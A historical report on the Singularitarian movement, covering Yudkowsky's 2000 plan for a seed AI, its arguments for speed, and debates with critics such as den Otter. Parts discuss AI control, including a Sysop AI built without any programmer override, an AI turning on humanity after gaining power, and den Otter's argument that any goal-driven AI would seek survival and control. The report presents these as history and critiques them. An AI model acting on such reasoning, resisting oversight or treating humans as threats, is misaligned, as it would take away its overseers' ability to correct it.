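# Singularitarians: how people have organised their work and lives around bringing about a safe singularity

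## Who the Singularitarians are and where the name came from

Singularitarians think that technology can create an intelligence greater than human intelligence, that this would be desirable if it is done well, and that they themselves should work to bring it about. They define the singularity as the point when this happens and the future stops being predictable by human standards. The movement took shape on an internet mailing list around 2000. In 2000 its best-known advocate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, to bring the singularity about sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the question of how to make one that was. Over the next quarter of a century, people who shared the aim of bringing about the singularity chose jobs that served it, gave money to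 it, tried to live long enough to see the singularity, and argued over whether to hurry.

Many people expect a singularity but do nothing about it. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an early introduction to the movement, did not count them as Singularitarians, because the name required advocacy and work. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave rough percentages for different levels of activism: 25% for helping when a chance comes along, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. He admitted that for the moment activism might mean waiting for something to do.

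### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument behind the movement before the movement existed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly use "superintelligence" instead of "ultraintelligent machine", meaning a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all tasks.

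Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. It would be the last invention humanity need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" opens with his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wrote this before the Singularitarian movement existed, but the claim already contains its programme.

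His argument establishes a direction and leaves the speed open. Worley filled the gap with a simple model, in which an AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next one in half the time. If the first design takes a year, the later ones take half a year, a quarter, an eighth, and the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years.

An unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last. If each takes twice as much, the faster processor only keeps pace with the harder problem, every doubling takes a year, and growth is exponential with no explosion at a fixed date. If the problems get harder faster than that, progress slows. Worley also assumed that nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule, could manufacture the chips as quickly as the AI designed them.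 Much of the later disagreement about how suddenly a singularity would arrive is about these assumptions.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, brought the word "singularity" into use. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a passage he wrote in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, comparing the arrival of greater intelligences to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, according to a 1958 tribute by his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Both meanings survive, and some authors use "singularity" for any very fast technological change.

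Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, described four routes to the event:

- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single entity.
- The connection between people and computers might grow so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman.
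- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Extrapolating from that trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the gradual enhancement of people through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and had hoped it would be safer than AI. He came to doubt this because amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and they would still have the aggression that humans evolved over millions of years, which a mind built from nothing might lack.

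Vinge argued for this unpredictability by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt roughly at the pace of natural selection, while humans can run through "what ifs" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations faster still would stand to humans somewhat as humans stand to animals. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind running at high speed and "strong superhumanity" for a different sort of mind. A thousand years of dog thoughts, he suggested, might never add up to one human insight, however fast they ran. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

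Vinge took human extinction seriously as a possible outcome, and did not think it was necessarily the most frightening one. Such a danger is now called an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Vinge did not think governments could forbid the singularity, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Yet he also held that people were free to set the initial conditions, just as a small push can start an avalanche in one direction or another.

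People who devote their lives to the singularity need to believe something like both of these claims. If nobody can influence the event, they have no work to do, and if governments can prevent it, they have to weigh preventing it against making it go well. Vinge was less certain than many of his readers that the singularity would happen. He granted that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed, in which case the computers of the early 1990s were less powerful than the brain by a factor of perhaps ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off and the singularity might never come.

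### The Extropians

The Extropians were the most eager audience for Vinge's ideas. They were a libertarian group within transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of their minds. Max More and Tom Morrow (the pen name of Tom Bell) started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and Extropians as those who seek to increase it. More recalled in the newsletter Roots of Progress that he and another graduate student founded the Extropy Institute when neither had any money. Its email list ran from the early 1990s, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* now lets readers search about 256,000 messages from 20 years.

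The list drew programmers, economists, novelists and cryptographers. In September 1998 its members argued for two weeks about Vinge's singularity, and a selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) shows some of those who took part. Hal Finney, a programmer who later worked on Bitcoin, opened by asking whether humans could understand posthumans at all. The economist Robin Hanson wrote four of the posts, and Vinge and Yudkowsky, who was about nineteen, wrote two each. The list also had contact with the cypherpunks, who wanted to use encryption to protect privacy against governments. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, passed the Extropians' figures on to the cypherpunks' list and teased a member there about how quiet the Extropians had become since he left them.

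The list's politics were strongly libertarian. The Observer's (1995) cover story on the group traced its theory in part to Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek. More's (2001) glossary of Extropian terms defined "deep anarchy" as the view that the state has no real existence and that people can abolish it only by changing beliefs and behaviour. The more radical "arch-anarchy" meant seeking freedom from the laws of nature as well. CryptoCoinsNews quotes Perry Metzger, a prominent member, describing himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist". The members did not much like leaders either. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Eric Watt Forste's marks of an Extropian included refusing to treat authorities as the final word and disagreeing with some other Extropian on at least one point.

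Several terms in the same glossary reflect the hope of escaping death. An "amortalist" opposes death, and "deathism" is the attitude that accepts or glorifies it. A person in cryonic suspension, preserved at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them, is "inactivate", meaning non-living but not permanently dead. More later ran the leading cryonics organisation for a decade. Others looked to uploading, the transfer of a personality from the brain to a computer. The date of the singularity mattered personally to people with these hopes, because a superintelligence might solve ageing in time to save them.

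Yudkowsky wrote that "Singularitarian grew out of transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which in turn grew out of libertarian science fiction. Singularitarians differed from Extropians mainly in their priorities. An Extropian might care about space settlement, digital cash, smart drugs and cryonics at the same time, while Singularitarians, on Worley's account, worked only on technologies that led to the singularity. They left other problems until afterwards, when those would either solve themselves or be solved much faster. Worley hoped his readers would help write the seed AI, Yudkowsky's term for a first AI that would start below human level and be built to redesign itself to become smarter. For safety, Worley looked to Friendly AI, also Yudkowsky's term, which means an AI designed so that its goals remain good for humans as it grows more capable.

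### Four definitions of one word

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991. In most accounts, it meant someone who believes the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky quoted the definition slightly differently, as someone who "advocates the idea" that technological progress will cause one. The word spread slowly. In December 2001, More still listed it among the obvious terms missing from his glossary.

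By then Yudkowsky had taken over the word. In a passage on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe, he recounts that Plus had done little with it, and that when he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that using technology to create greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and works to that end". This definition refers to the Singularity as an event rather than as a concept, which was how Plus had meant it.

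Yudkowsky owned the word but had little control over how others used it. In September 2000 John Smart, a member of the Singularitarians' list, wanted a formal vote on renaming the group "Singularians", and an Extropian, John Grigg, proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky replied that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. Others used the name for their own projects. Sandberg's *Transhuman Page*, a collection of links, listed a "Singularity Club" that offered mutual aid to "Transtopian Singularitarians".

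Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, argued that "singularitarian" should refer only to people who advocate developing superintelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined the word more loosely in his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as anyone who understands the singularity and has "reflected on its implications for his or her own life". His idea of the singularity was also broader than Vinge's event, since he meant a period of extremely rapid technological change.

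A hypothetical nurse in 2006, Anna, has read Kurzweil and is convinced. She expects technology to be changing faster than anyone can follow by the middle of the century, and she has taken up running and changed her diet in the hope of living to see it. She does nothing else about it. Anna is a Singularitarian by Kurzweil's definition and by Plus's, at least in the version that requires only belief. She is not one by Yudkowsky's definition, because she does nothing to make the singularity more likely, or by Anissimov's.

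If she left nursing to raise money for gene therapy and faster computers, because she wanted to speed up progress as a whole, Yudkowsky would accept her as a Singularitarian. He explicitly let people define the singularity as drastic change through accelerated progress. Anissimov would accept her only if she moved her efforts to superintelligence. All four definitions would then fit her, provided that she wanted the result for everybody, because Yudkowsky withheld the name from anyone who sought only a private singularity.

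Anna is harder to classify if she becomes afraid of superintelligence. She still expects it, thinks it will probably kill everyone, and gives up her job to campaign against it. She remains a Singularitarian in Plus's and Kurzweil's senses, because she believes in the singularity as firmly as before and has rearranged her life around it, but in the activist senses she has become an opponent. Real people have changed their minds in this way, and calling supporters and opponents alike Singularitarians hides what they disagree about.

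The looser uses of the word prevailed. By 2013, according to *Singularitarianism* by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala on the website LessWrong, some people applied it to anyone who predicted a singularity, and Yudkowsky had suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". Fewer and fewer people wanted the label in any sense, and hardly anyone was willing to accept it, according to Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014). Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, complained that others took him for a Singularitarian whenever he called himself a transhumanist or spoke warmly of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The futurist David Wood, however, wrote in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* that he has the word on his business card and hopes more people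 will come to share the views behind it.

In the rest of this report, "Singularitarian" means someone who called themselves one, in the activist sense unless the context is Kurzweil. Many people who later worked on the same problem never adopted the name, including most AI safety researchers, most of the rationalist community around LessWrong, and most effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to choose the careers and donations that do the most good. This report counts such groups as heirs only where there is a documented link, such as a common founder, a grant, or a member's own account of where the ideas came from.

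## 1999 to 2001: A plan to create superhuman AI as soon as possible

Yudkowsky chose his life's work before there was a movement to join. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post of September 1998, he recalled reading in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* that the world would one day "pass beyond our understanding". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading the book, he published an essay, *Staring Into the Singularity*. In *Sites*, a message of November 1996, he told the Extropians that the essay contained an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

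Between 1999 and 2001 Yudkowsky turned this slogan into a mailing list, a set of principles, a plan with dates and costs, and an institute. He published *The Singularitarian Principles* and *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, but both survive in versions he edited in April 2001. In October 2000 he had looked through the Principles and decided they needed revision, and the passages on Friendly AI in the later text are probably additions. His messages to the Extropians are dated, so they show which arguments he was already making in 1999 and early 2000.

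### A mailing list for people who wanted to act

In April 1999, Yudkowsky invited the Extropians to apply for a new mailing list whose members would help each other bring about the singularity as fast as possible (*LIST*, 1999). He had heard complaints that the Extropians' own list had too little discussion of what to do now, no members with the resources to do anything, and too many bad posts.

He therefore approved each applicant himself. He asked strangers for a draft of their first post, or for details such as how long they had known about the singularity, what skills they would bring and which known Extropians could vouch for them. Members had to offer time, brains, influence or money, and he set the standard for each by supply and demand. The movement had plenty of brains and little money, so he expected to relax the dedication requirement enough to admit "any random millionaire" with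 a slight interest.

Members marked their messages with tags, such as BUSI for business proposals, MEME for ways of popularising the singularity, and RES for things they needed or could give away. Yudkowsky's sample messages included an offer of 100 megabytes of web space, a request for a brain scan, and news of an open-source program for nanotechnology design. He barred discussion of philosophy, ethics, self-improvement, and whether a given future was desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to argue about those had to use the Extropians' list, where most of the surviving objections to his programme come from.

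In *Singularitarians policy*, written four days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1999) answered questions about who could join the list. People trying to bring about the singularity could belong even if they stayed silent for five years, but people who were merely curious could not, because members would share business ideas less freely in front of spectators. When asked if the list was only for the rich, he said it was also for volunteers, writers, students and researchers, but had to be good enough for busy people to read.

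The list launched on 11 April, and a parody appeared the next day. Burkhead (1999), in *LIST*, announced the "Gooies", who wanted to bring about grey goo (a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes everything) as fast as possible. He copied parts of the charter almost word for word, including the pooling of time, brains, influence and money, and promised that the Gooies would use any AI that became available to make goo. The parody works because the charter concerned only how to reach the singularity quickly. A group could follow all its rules while building something terrible, and the members had agreed not to discuss on the list whether they were doing so.

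Another mailing list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked people by how strange a future they could discuss calmly. The list covered transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks.

### Nine principles and the conduct they ask for

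Yudkowsky first tried to write principles that defined exactly who was a Singularitarian. He found he had to hedge most of them until they were no longer interesting, and he kept only four as definitions. The other five describe what he thought most Singularitarians believed, and someone could reject any of these and still be a Singularitarian.

The four definitions are called Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism. On Singularity, Yudkowsky thought that the details of what a person expects should hardly affect what they do. Someone who expects faster economic growth to end hunger should divide their efforts about the same way as someone who expects every human to be uploaded into a private paradise. In practice, he wrote, the belief changes people. Those who try to picture a mind much more rational than their own begin to notice which of their habits are merely human, and can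 try to remove them, counteract them or use them.

The percentages are based on the principle of activism and run from 25% for occasional help to 80% for planning and creating opportunities. He meant them mainly to measure will. Many supporters lack the time and talent to create opportunities, and he did not hold that against them as long as they wanted to act.

Under the principle of Ultratechnology, supporters had to treat the singularity as a natural event that people cause with machines. Yudkowsky allowed religious motives as long as they did not affect the engineering, and suggested that believers mention them once at most. He said that a person who wanted to bring about Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist". He was strict because he expected cranks to turn up as soon as the movement became public.

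Under the principle of globalism, a Singularitarian was expected to share the fate of everyone else. Yudkowsky compared "Singularitarian" with "libertarian", which means a person who wants liberty for a whole society, whatever their reasons. A selfish person could join if they believed others would get the same benefits, and so could a person who expected superintelligence to exterminate humanity, if they expected to die too. Anyone who thought the first group to build AI would control the universe had to be willing to let another Singularitarian build it.

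The first of the descriptive principles, Apotheosis, is the hope of endless growth in mind and life for every human being. Yudkowsky said that this could never be a promise, but that the hope freed him from the guilt that comes with an ordinary comfortable life. He could look at cruelty, poverty and death without turning away because he was working to end all of them permanently. Many causes give their supporters some relief of this kind, but few offer the hope of solving every problem at once, and a person who accepts that hope has a strong reason to drop everything else.

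Solidarity concerns the survival of the species, which he thought depended on creating the singularity as fast as possible. He wrote that even if superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, himself included, creating it might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better is less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

The principle of Intelligence was meant to protect supporters from their own enthusiasm. They were supposed to be able to laugh at themselves, and never to excuse bad thinking because it helped the cause. In November 1999 Yudkowsky had called himself an ethical fanatic in a message to the Extropians and asked what anyone could offer a Singularitarian as a bribe. In the Principles he again conceded that he might be a fanatic, but not a stupid one.

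The principle of independence means treating the singularity as a personal goal. If all the others died in a "tragic trucking accident", the last Singularitarian would carry on alone. Yudkowsky illustrated the principle with Alice, who has money, Bob, who has a plan, and Carol, who has the skill to carry it out. Alice gives Bob a million dollars, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. In most organisations Bob would owe Alice gratitude, and Carol would owe Bob obedience. Among Singularitarians nobody owes anybody anything, because Alice is using Bob to reach her own goal, and Carol is using Bob to spend more time writing AI. Yudkowsky admitted that it remained to be seen how well this would work, and that the principle might be more his own philosophy than anybody else's.

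When Grigg jokingly suggested the name "Eliezerarians" in September 2000, Yudkowsky told him to read the Principle of Independence, and said that people cared what Yudkowsky thought only because they were all "walking in the same direction". The joke had some basis, because Yudkowsky had written the principles, the plan and the design for the AI, and he decided who could join the first list. Even without formal authority over the others, he would have had more influence than any of them.

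The last principle, nonsuppression, is that supporters should not ban, delay or sabotage other people's technologies, including those they consider dangerous. They may compete with rival projects, try to convert the people who run them, and fight back against a project that deliberately acts against them.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set out how to get from the state of the world in 2000 to a superhuman AI. He had sketched parts of it in June 1999, when Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he needed three things: massive hardware, volunteers who could write a new kind of software, and the will of the computing community. He designed the plan backwards, from the seed AI to programs that somebody could start writing at once. Put in the order in which people would carry them out, the main steps were:

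1. Volunteers write a new programming language, Flare, and a simple AI framework, Aicore, and publish the source code so that anyone can test and improve it.
2. Companies adopt the framework because it makes their software cheaper to write and maintain, and an industry grows up around it, as one had around the free operating system Linux.
3. A research team uses the industry's advances to build a seed AI.
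4. The team runs the seed AI on rented supercomputers, where it improves itself until it is more intelligent than any human.

Yudkowsky wanted an industry because he thought no single project could afford to write a mind. By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that made it cheaper would pay for its own development. To analyse a firm's cash flow, for example, the firm's programmer would write a module describing how cash flow behaves, and Aicore would supply the general skills of planning, prediction and design. If the AI had already learned to spot anomalies in another field, it would need only a little experience to spot them in the accounts.

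Another reason he chose programming as the first market was that humans have a visual cortex for seeing but no part of the brain devoted to code. He compared a programmer to a blind painter who places one pixel at a time. An AI with a built-in sense for code would be useful to customers while learning the skill it needed to improve itself. As evidence that this could work, he cited Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had found new strategies in a game and new designs for chips.

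Very little of this existed. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware", meaning advertising software that nobody has written. He also thought that nobody else could write the AI framework without help from a specialist like him. His argument for the market was fairly ordinary. The step from a useful programming tool to a mind that could redesign itself was the doubtful one, and Eurisko was weak evidence for it because it had never come close to doing that.

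The plan depended on a few people with money. Yudkowsky wrote that the easiest route needed rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, chief executives who did not object to it, and politicians and television producers who paid no attention. The Singularity Institute would collect donations and apply for grants. It would begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. He guessed that it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He knew of three people who might work part-time if no money came, though progress would be slow.

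He did not want to run the institute himself. He thought he lacked the personality of a founder and should spend his time on the AI. So he advertised for someone with charisma, drive and organisational talent, and asked readers who knew of such a person to call him.

He derived the deadline from what he called "CRNS time", for "Current Rate No Singularity", the date a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present rate and nobody intervened. The middle of his range was 2010 or slightly earlier for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI, and 2040 for uploading. AI would therefore arrive about ten years after nanotechnology. To close that gap, he set the target for AI at 2010, and preferred 2005 to be safe.

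Yudkowsky also planned for failure. He thought that if governments restricted AI, the project might have to move to Australia or China, so it should keep copies of its work in several countries and be ready to accept encrypted code from anonymous volunteers. If nanotechnology arrived before AI, some people would have to survive in space stations, beyond the reach of the fighting that followed. He thought the best preparation was to design a crude seed AI in advance that could make up for its lack of intelligence with the enormous computing power nanotechnology would provide. He also considered storing the knowledge of AI in Australia, where he thought people might survive a nuclear war.

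### The institute and the parts of the plan it dropped

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. Two months earlier, in *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) had released a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for a seed AI, claiming that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He now believed that a much smaller effort might be enough, and added a note at the top of the plan saying that much of it was obsolete.

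The institute did not intend to publish its source code, and thought it might not need an AI industry at all. A private research team would design a single seed AI, which would develop in three stages. These replaced the plan's fourteen technological stages, which ran from the first version of Flare to the singularity. The instructions for setting up an institute had served their purpose. Yudkowsky kept the original strategy as a fallback in case seed AI turned out to be harder than he expected.

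The change made the project cheaper but removed a check on its theory. Under the original plan, the team would have learned within a few years whether companies found Aicore useful, and if they didn't, that would have been a warning that the theory was wrong. A private team funded by donors had no customers to provide that test, and its success depended almost entirely on whether Yudkowsky was right about how intelligence works.

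Raising money became easier in April 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxes. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, passed on a longer version of the news, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, which lists the Singularity Institute's work at the time as analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the singularity, and making a first attempt to persuade other AI projects to take up Friendly AI. The Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was still to bring about the singularity directly.

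### What an ordinary supporter could do

Most people who read the plan had neither a million dollars nor the skill to write an AI. Worley told them to educate themselves first, then look through a To Do List for something that suited them. He told them to search the archives of SL4 and the Extropians' list before asking questions. Readers with technical knowledge were the most welcome, since one of them might help with the seed AI "rather than die a starving artist in some gutter".

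Yudkowsky considered writing websites and articles the main way anyone could help immediately, including people who could not program, since it required only intelligence, some writing ability, a computer and a lot of time. He had been producing them as a volunteer for three years. Their purpose was to let likely helpers know that the singularity was possible, that some people were working towards it, and where to find the mailing list.

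Worley wrote that Singularitarians were not interested in spreading their ideas to everyone, although he expected the ideas to spread by themselves eventually. The plan needed only a few excellent programmers to write the seed AI and a few rich people to pay for it. Yudkowsky believed that even charities that appeal to the public get about 80% of their money from a few large donors. Publicity could also create opponents, and the safest path relied on hardly anyone outside the technology world hearing about the singularity or believing in it.

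Globalism also made conversion unnecessary. Unlike missionaries who think that only believers will be saved, Singularitarians expected the singularity to affect believers and unbelievers in the same way. Yudkowsky saw that it was ethically awkward to leave the average person out of humanity's victory, but he thought the question hardly mattered because the idea would spread anyway. This answer didn't address whether people should have a say in the singularity, and under the original plan most of them would have had none.

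Worley also asked frightened people not to block the work, and to help develop safe versions of AI and nanotechnology instead, so that those who wanted to live without a singularity could do so while others went ahead.

### The arguments for hurrying

Yudkowsky's simplest argument for speed was that 150,000 people die every day. He thought a superintelligence could end death by ageing and disease, so each day of delay meant deaths that it could have prevented. He made this argument in the Principles and, before revising that text, in a message of March 2000. His four grandparents were all alive, and he wanted them to stay alive until the singularity.

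The daily deaths have to be weighed against the risk that a superintelligence would kill everyone. At 150,000 a day, about 55 million people die in a year, a little under 1% of the six billion who were alive at the time. If a superintelligence would either save everyone or kill everyone, a year of safety work that raised the chance of success by one percentage point would save about 60 million lives on average, slightly more than would be lost during the delay. There was a lot of room to improve the odds, since in March 2000 Yudkowsky called the motives of a superhuman AI "a coinflip". The daily deaths are a good reason to hurry only if waiting does little to make AI safer, or if something else is likely to kill everyone in the meantime.

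He thought that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code, which limited what further work on control could achieve. In the Principles he wrote that delay would leave humanity with the same fundamental options. Worley was more hopeful about safety, and expected research on Friendly AI to reduce the danger significantly within a few years. He still saw no reason to wait, because the same research would bring the singularity closer and make it safer. That is true only as long as work on safety keeps pace with work on intelligence. If a project learns how to build a powerful mind before it learns how to give that mind good goals, it has to either wait or take the risk.

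Yudkowsky's other reason was nanotechnology. He believed its development would inevitably lead to a very short global war, which he called "nanowar", that could kill everyone. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI, but expected nanowar before 2015. He estimated that he could finish his own AI in 2006 at the earliest, but that the war might come as early as 2003. He thought someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he preferred the superintelligence because a mind can at least have a conscience.

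In an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky explained how to make such choices. One estimates how likely each possible future becomes if one takes a given action, multiplies each probability by the value of that future, and adds up the results:

value of an action = sum of (probability of each future × value of that future).

In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the singularity. Another lowers these chances to 20% and 45%. If the singularity is worth 1, nanowar −*k*, and everything else 0, the first action is worth 0.50 − 0.30*k* and the second 0.45 − 0.20*k*. The second is therefore better if *k* is greater than 0.5, meaning that nanowar would be more than half as bad as the singularity would be good.

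Yudkowsky said that he had never used the arithmetic. Rough magnitudes were enough for him, and he warned readers not to trust the method when small changes in their assumptions would change the answer. This warning applied to his own case for hurrying, which depended on whether seed AI or nanotechnology would arrive first. Nobody had built either, and his own 95% range for nanotechnology ran from 2002 to 2020. Nobody had built a seed AI by 2010, and no nanowar had broken out by 2015. The deadline that made the plan urgent was wrong, although a single outcome cannot refute the probabilities he had given.

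Yudkowsky argued separately that superintelligence was inevitable, because if humanity survived another thousand years, someone would build an AI or enhance a human brain, whatever safeguards were in place. He also argued that if a species could remain at the human level of intelligence forever, an earlier one should have filled the universe by now, including the Earth, and none has. This inevitability would give people a reason to prepare for superintelligence at some point in the next thousand years, but not to finish one by 2010 unless another danger was closer, so here too Yudkowsky needed the forecast of nanowar.

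This raises the question of why he did not simply campaign against nanotechnology, if he was so afraid of it. He gave several reasons in the Principles:

- A ban in the western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, who would do it in secret.
- Some transhumanists feared AI and put their hopes in nanotechnology. If each side tried to suppress the other, both would lose to people with less foresight.
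- Fear spreads. A politician who had learned to regulate nanotechnology would soon regulate AI as well.
- Nobody knew enough to choose between technologies. Nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for the hardware on which AI would run.

The argument from secrecy is the most important of these, but his own example shows its limits. He compared a ban to a refusal to build nuclear weapons in the Second World War, which could have let Hitler win. Yet he fully supported stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. So he accepted that governments could restrict a dangerous technology after they had developed it, and objected only to earlier restrictions. He also assumed that earlier restrictions would bind only the democracies.

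In March 2000 Dan Fabulich, another member of the Extropians' list, pointed out a practical difficulty with banning AI. Yudkowsky's plan began with a better programming language and a good debugger, a tool for finding errors in code, and Fabulich asked whether anyone was going to outlaw debuggers. Early work towards a seed AI would have looked like ordinary software, so legislators would have had trouble telling the two apart.

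### The debate with den Otter

The most persistent critic on the list, who signed himself den Otter, wanted to live forever and hoped to become superintelligent by uploading. He objected to building another mind that would get there first. In March 1999 he told Yudkowsky that any superintelligence other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, because no human could predict it. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which he called fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and underestimated minds beyond human imagination. He concluded that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he could take part in it, and proposed going to Mars in the meantime.

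Yudkowsky replied that there was effectively no chance of some people being transformed while the rest died. He argued that anyone whose self survived the change would not kill everyone else, and that all humans would share the same fate. He later made this idea the principle of Globalism.

A year later, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the argument by proposing to build a "Sysop" (system operator), an AI that would let all other minds do what they liked except harm each other. Den Otter could still upload himself and become far more intelligent, but the Sysop would always be more intelligent than he was. Yudkowsky considered a seed AI with such instructions a realistic possibility before 2015, but he did not think the same of den Otter's hope of uploading a thousand people together.

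Even if they could, he argued, they would need a Sysop, because none of the thousand could trust the others. If attack were easier than defence, they would fight until one of them owned the solar system, and each would have a 0.1% chance of winning. The winner would gain little, since nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much matter. They would do better to agree on a system that kept the peace and divided the resources equally, but they couldn't trust any human to run it.

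Yudkowsky compared this 0.1% with a chance of about 30% for the AI. When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky said that the 0.1% assumed one winner among a thousand candidates, and that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". Den Otter replied that the AI's real chance could then be anything, including less than 0.1%, and that AI was "just another blind gamble". He was right about the 30%, and the comparison was worth little because Yudkowsky had made that number up. But den Otter had no estimate of his own, and his alternative required people to upload themselves before anyone else built an AI.

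He also asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it, because he expected that the anxiety other people would feel about such a plan would outweigh the danger of not having one. The programmers would have to get the Sysop right the first time. Den Otter suggested building between three and ten Sysops that would act by majority vote, like the computers in a passenger jet. This would protect people against a random fault in one machine, but if all the Sysops had the same mistaken goals, the majority would be wrong too.

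Yudkowsky believed that if the AI did not kill everyone in the first few hours, people would be safe for ever. Grigg objected that an AI might turn against humanity years or centuries later, after people had trusted it with more and more power. Yudkowsky answered that such minds would think so fast that they would live through millennia in those first hours, and would already have reached their conclusions. Den Otter thought the speed made matters worse, because a mind that lived through thousands of years in an afternoon would have that much more time to change, and billions of years still lay ahead.

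They disagreed more fundamentally about morality. Yudkowsky thought moral questions might have objectively correct answers that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see. If so, an AI that found the answers would act on them, and humans clever enough to follow its reasoning would agree, even if it decided that they had to die. If not, the AI would keep following its programmers' instructions. Den Otter called objective morality wild speculation and compared it to the tooth fairy. He argued that goals always belong to someone, and that an AI with any goal would have to stay alive and control its surroundings, which would make other minds a threat to it.

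Yudkowsky's view implied that people could build a superintelligence without first working out what goals it should have, because the AI would either discover them itself or follow its instructions. Den Otter thought nothing would correct a mistake. By December 2004 Yudkowsky was writing that he had been wrong to think superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent, and he later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier obsolete.

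## 2000 to 2010: Why safety came to outrank speed

Yudkowsky changed his mind about speed in stages. Within eight months of co-founding the Singularity Institute, he began to worry about whether an AI would be benevolent. He changed his design in response, but he was still in a hurry to build it. In late 2002 he decided that he could not safely start until he knew much more.

He told this story in twelve blog posts in 2008, which he later collected in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017). He gave his earlier selves names like "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001". He wrote the posts years after the events to show how an intelligent person can stay wrong for a long time, so they are better evidence of which arguments he gave up than of exactly when he gave them up.

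### From moral machines to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) looks back at his 1997 self, who felt intuitively that a superintelligence would be moral and wanted a better argument for this belief. He settled on the argument that if some things really are right, a superintelligence would probably find out what they are, and if nothing is, a world in which an AI kills everyone is no worse than any other. Building the AI would therefore do good in the first case and no harm in the second, so a person who didn't know which was true should build it.

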